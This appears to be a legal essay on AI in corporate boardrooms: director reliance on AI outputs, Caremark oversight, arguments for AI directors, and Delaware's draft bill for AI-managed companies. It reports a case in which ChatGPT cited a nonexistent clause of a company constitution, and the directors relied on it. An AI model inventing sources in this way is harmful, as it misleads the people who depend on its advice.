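Section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on any other "person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the person was chosen with reasonable care. An AI is not a person, so its output probably does not count as expert advice on its own. If the finance director checks an AI's forecast and presents it to the board, the other directors can rely on the finance director. A director who privately asks a chatbot to summarise the board papers has a weaker claim to this protection.

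Langenbucher thinks courts need not decide whether an AI is more like a calculator or a consultant. She would increase scrutiny the more a board relies on help and the less discretion the law gives it. She compares two boards. One runs a drug company and invests in research after seeing results from AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures. The results may be wrong, but weighing that risk is a normal business judgment, even if nobody can explain how the system works. The other board runs a bank and lets an opaque AI approve loans. The AI may discriminate unlawfully by using first names as a proxy for sex or ethnicity, and the board has no discretion to risk breaking the law.

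Directors may not give up their authority, and Langenbucher holds that a board does so if it commits itself to following an AI's recommendation, whatever that turns out to be. The three humans in the example did not give up their authority if they weighed the AIs' objections and changed their minds. The workaround for Delaware's natural-person rule, in which shareholders elect a director to vote as an AI recommends, would violate this limit. A violation may be difficult to prove, since a director who always agrees with the AI can say that it was always right.

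Boards that use AI to watch for fraud or safety problems also have to monitor the AI. Matera argues that the *Caremark* standard has not changed but that the evidence of good faith has. A board has not ignored a warning if its system never gave one. But if alerts suddenly stop while whistleblowers and regulators are complaining, the silence is itself a warning, and directors who do nothing about it may be acting in bad faith. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that courts should defer to directors under the business judgment rule only where AI informs human judgment and does not replace it, because otherwise the rule would protect "abdication".

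Delaware's courts had issued no final decision applying *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance by mid-2026, according to lawyers writing in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. Australian judges have come closer to the subject, and *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes two cases. In *ASIC v Bekier*, which concerned the directors of the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through their board papers, but objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy. In the second case, two directors of a small company asked ChatGPT, rather than a lawyer, how to remove a third shareholder, and ChatGPT cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. Justice Black found that the two had treated the third shareholder oppressively, and remarked that ChatGPT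 "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

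## Is the law being changed to let AI run companies, and should it be?

Delaware is considering a draft bill, dated 2 June 2026, that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a separate kind of business with an AI agent as its manager and no board. The bill would not put an AI on a corporation's board. Some legal writers want to go further and repeal or relax the rule that directors must be natural persons. A limited test is easier to defend than repeal, but the draft is weak on who must monitor the AI, and it would keep most of the evidence from the public.

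### The case for repeal

Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, would let corporations choose whether to have AI directors alongside human ones. Choice is the strongest part of the case. Delaware already lets a charter waive damages for directors' carelessness and give one director more votes than another, so it seems odd to forbid companies from choosing AI directors. Investors who distrust an AI director could buy shares elsewhere. Daeenabi adds that AI directors can benefit a company in ways humans cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring human directors fail, and that changing the requirement would be legally simple.

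*AI Directors and the Independence Illusion*, from the European Corporate Governance Institute, criticizes the alternative of human directors for their lack of independence. Stock-exchange rules and federal law have long aimed to make directors independent of the managers they monitor. But managers usually approve candidates before they are appointed, so those who reach a board tend to have got on well with management. A version on Oxford Law Blogs says that "selection itself creates dependence". An AI has no friendships with managers, but somebody still has to select it. The same problem returns if management chooses the system or writes its instructions, and managers can adjust software much more easily than they can influence a colleague.

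Human directors rarely pay damages, which also supports repeal because shareholders would give up less by accepting an AI. However, employees, lenders and neighbours have no say in what shareholders accept. They can sue the company, but would recover little if it is bankrupt. The amendment is also less simple than it looks, because directors' duties would need rewriting too, as Li's proposal shows.

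Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, also wants AI systems to vote alongside humans, and suggests some routes that don't require repealing current law. A corporation could use a power of attorney, place the AI inside a company, or amend its bylaws to delegate decisions to the AI. None of these would produce a valid AI director in Delaware. A director who signs over their judgment is abandoning their duties, a company is not a natural person, and section 141(a) lets the charter, not the bylaws, move power away from the board. Kelley accepts that current law confines AI to non-voting roles.

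### Why other firms can have non-human managers

The rule that directors must be natural persons applies to corporations, but another company can manage a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC). Google could therefore manage an LLC, but it could not be a director of Microsoft.

Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, thinks this difference is a sensible line to draw for AI. It is not just a historical accident, since a 1914 model partnership law already counted corporations as persons. Rhee suggests that partnerships and LLCs get more freedom from lawmakers because they are mostly small firms whose owners negotiate their own terms, while corporations can raise money from thousands of strangers and affect the whole economy. After a scandal like Enron, the public wants to know which people were responsible.

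When a company manages another firm, courts can still trace a decision through a chain of companies to the humans who made it. In *USACafes*, a Delaware case from 1991, investors in a limited partnership complained that it had sold its assets too cheaply. The partnership's manager was a corporation, whose directors had allegedly taken side payments from the buyer. Formally, the directors owed duties only to their own corporation, but the court let the investors bring claims against them. If an AI made the decision, Rhee says, there is "no terminal natural person". Rhee quotes Gramitto Ricci's article, which likewise says that for AI "no human safeguard exists".

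Rhee would nevertheless let a sufficiently advanced AI manage a firm as a legal person in its own right. The AI would have to distinguish itself from the rest of the world, think without close human control, learn in pursuit of its goals and act on what it learned, but it would not have to be conscious. It would take no salary and, Rhee argues, would be a better fiduciary than a human because it would lack greed and divided loyalties. This argument assumes that the AI would reliably pursue the goals its owners set, which nobody can yet guarantee.

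Rhee would limit AI managers to private firms that are not corporations, and suggests excluding firms with more than $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets or 5,000 employees. Firms with AI managers would register with the federal government and contribute to a fund for liabilities that insurance might not cover. A uniform federal rule would make an AI manager easy to remove. But Rhee would also let corporations own AI-managed subsidiaries, so a corporation with an all-human board could place much of its business under AI managers.

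Some states have already loosened the law for these other firms. Tennessee and Wyoming let a "smart contract", a program that runs on a blockchain, manage an LLC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, note that one of them argued in 2023 that the law in several states doesn't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern had earlier argued that an LLC could exist with no owners at all. Rhee rejects this because the statutes let an LLC survive without an owner only long enough to find a new one.

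### What Delaware's draft would create

According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Norm Ai, a legal AI company run by John Nay, leads the partnership developing the AIC with the office of Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) had a subcommittee working on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which the state relaxes some rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune (2026) that the state should "wrap AI in legal form", which would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

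Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AIC has a single owner, called the member, which designates an AI agent as manager. The agent can be any software that makes "autonomous decisions" towards set goals without routine human supervision. It runs the business and must leave a signed record of every action. The agent does not need legal personality because the AIC is the legal person that makes contracts and faces lawsuits.

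The draft gives humans a small role. During the test, the member must be a Delaware business entity rather than an individual. It gives the AIC's registered agent, who accepts legal papers in Delaware, the name of a human representative. The representative receives the papers, can act for the member and submits to the authority of Delaware's courts. The draft doesn't require the representative to approve the AI's decisions, or even to read them. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the member must run the business and designate a new AI agent within 30 days.

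The draft would not change Section 141(b), because it amends Title 6 of the state's code and the corporation law is in Title 8. However, one clause lets the supervising committee exempt applicants from "Code provisions" and does not exclude Title 8. A corporation could conceivably ask for an exemption to put an AI on its own board, but this would have little to do with the test, which has to run through an AIC.

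An AIC might still come close to running a corporation. If a charter can give the board's powers to another "person" under section 141(a), that person could presumably be an AIC. Rhee thinks a charter may restrict a board but may abolish it only in a close corporation. Other scholars disagree, and Delaware's courts had not settled the question when Rhee wrote.

The draft's wording also does not seem to stop one AIC from managing an LLC that owns a second AIC. An AIC may not be a member of another AIC, but an LLC may be, and a company can manage an LLC. The committee could still refuse to approve the arrangement.

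### Who would pay for the AI's mistakes

Suppose an AIC has $1 million in cash and no debts, and the state has set its minimum capital at $500,000. Its agent breaks a contract, causing a customer $3 million in losses. The AIC owes the full amount but can pay only $1 million. The draft protects the member from the AIC's debts, and from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument, as long as the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the agent acted. On that basis, the customer loses the remaining $2 million.

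Other clauses suggest a different result. The member must keep the AIC adequately capitalized, which requires, among other things, that its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum capital. With $3 million of debts, the AIC would need more than $3.5 million in assets, so the member would have to add over $2.5 million. Creditors may enforce this obligation. Read literally, these clauses remove much of the protection the draft gives the member elsewhere. The legislature should settle the conflict before passing the bill, because investors and customers need to know which reading is right.

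The member is liable even for a well-funded AIC if it used the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

The draft handles the problem of what software "knows" more neatly. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier who accuses an AIC of deception would therefore not have to start by proving what happened inside the system.

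The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself to enforce them. This matters less than it would in a corporation, because an AIC has no other shareholders to protect. Creditors could still suffer if the member ran the company carelessly, and the draft gives them no direct way to enforce these duties.

### How the state would supervise the test

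A committee would decide on each application, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice, or people they designate. A test could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut down their AI agent. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. Participants would remain subject to civil damages and to the state's criminal and consumer-protection laws.

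The test would be narrower than the publicity suggests. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. An AIC probably couldn't run a shop like that during the test, because the draft allows testing only with "counterparties", which it defines to exclude individual people. This would protect consumers, but lawmakers would learn little about how AI-run companies treat them.

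The public would learn even less, because any record that a participant submits to the state, or that the state obtains while supervising the test, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. This includes applications, periodic reports and complaints. Outsiders could see an AIC's name, owner and purpose in its formation papers, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Interim reports would be optional. GovTech reported that Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI commission, had promised a process with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start". The draft falls well short of this, and could be improved by requiring serious incidents to be published with trade secrets removed.

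### Objections from Congress and rules in other states

No legislator had introduced the draft bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house of Delaware's legislature, because it imposes a tax. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October to request documents about the AIC. The request does not stop Delaware from passing the bill.

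Rhee thinks Congress has a reason to take an interest, because states compete to register companies and might grant AI systems legal status too freely. Rhee also finds it hard to imagine Delaware having special technological expertise. The test's supporters in Delaware argue that it would show how autonomous AI businesses operate, according to Spotlight Delaware. But State Senator Stephanie Hansen also told Delaware News, the state's news service, that it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", which is the kind of motive that worries Rhee.

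Nevada, unlike Delaware, requires all company officers to be natural persons, so an AI could not be a Nevada corporation's president or treasurer. California's law is less clear, according to National Law Review, because its corporations code defines "person" only as including corporations and humans, which might allow an AI president. Delaware is stricter outside business. Since 23 April 2026, it has barred nonhuman entities from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

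### How the AIC fares against Gramitto Ricci's objections

Gramitto Ricci gave his interview five years before the draft appeared, so applying what he said to the AIC requires inference. His first objection, that Delaware requires human directors, does not apply to a company without a board. The AIC avoids that requirement, but this is no reason to drop it for corporations.

The draft partly meets his demand that someone repair the harm. An AIC must hold real money, and the presumptions about knowledge and intent should make it easier to sue. But a large loss could exceed the AIC's capital, and whether the member must cover the rest depends on how a court reads the conflicting clauses. Strine's proposal to pass liability up the chain of owners meets the demand more firmly.

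Gramitto Ricci also wants accountability to prevent harm, and for this the AIC depends on the people behind the member. They have money at risk, so they have a reason to be careful even if the AI does not, and the draft lets them change or shut down the agent. But it does not clearly oblige anyone to monitor the AI from day to day. The draft would come closer to what he wants if it gave the human representative that duty and let the attorney general enforce it.

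His fear that humans will defer to machines still applies to an AIC. It has no human directors, but the people who run the member might hesitate to overrule an agent that had made them money for a year.

The draft does not address his concern that a conscious AI might suffer. Its definition of an AI agent would cover both conscious and unconscious systems, and the applicant must be able to terminate either. He objects to that risk absolutely, so better capital rules would not change his answer.
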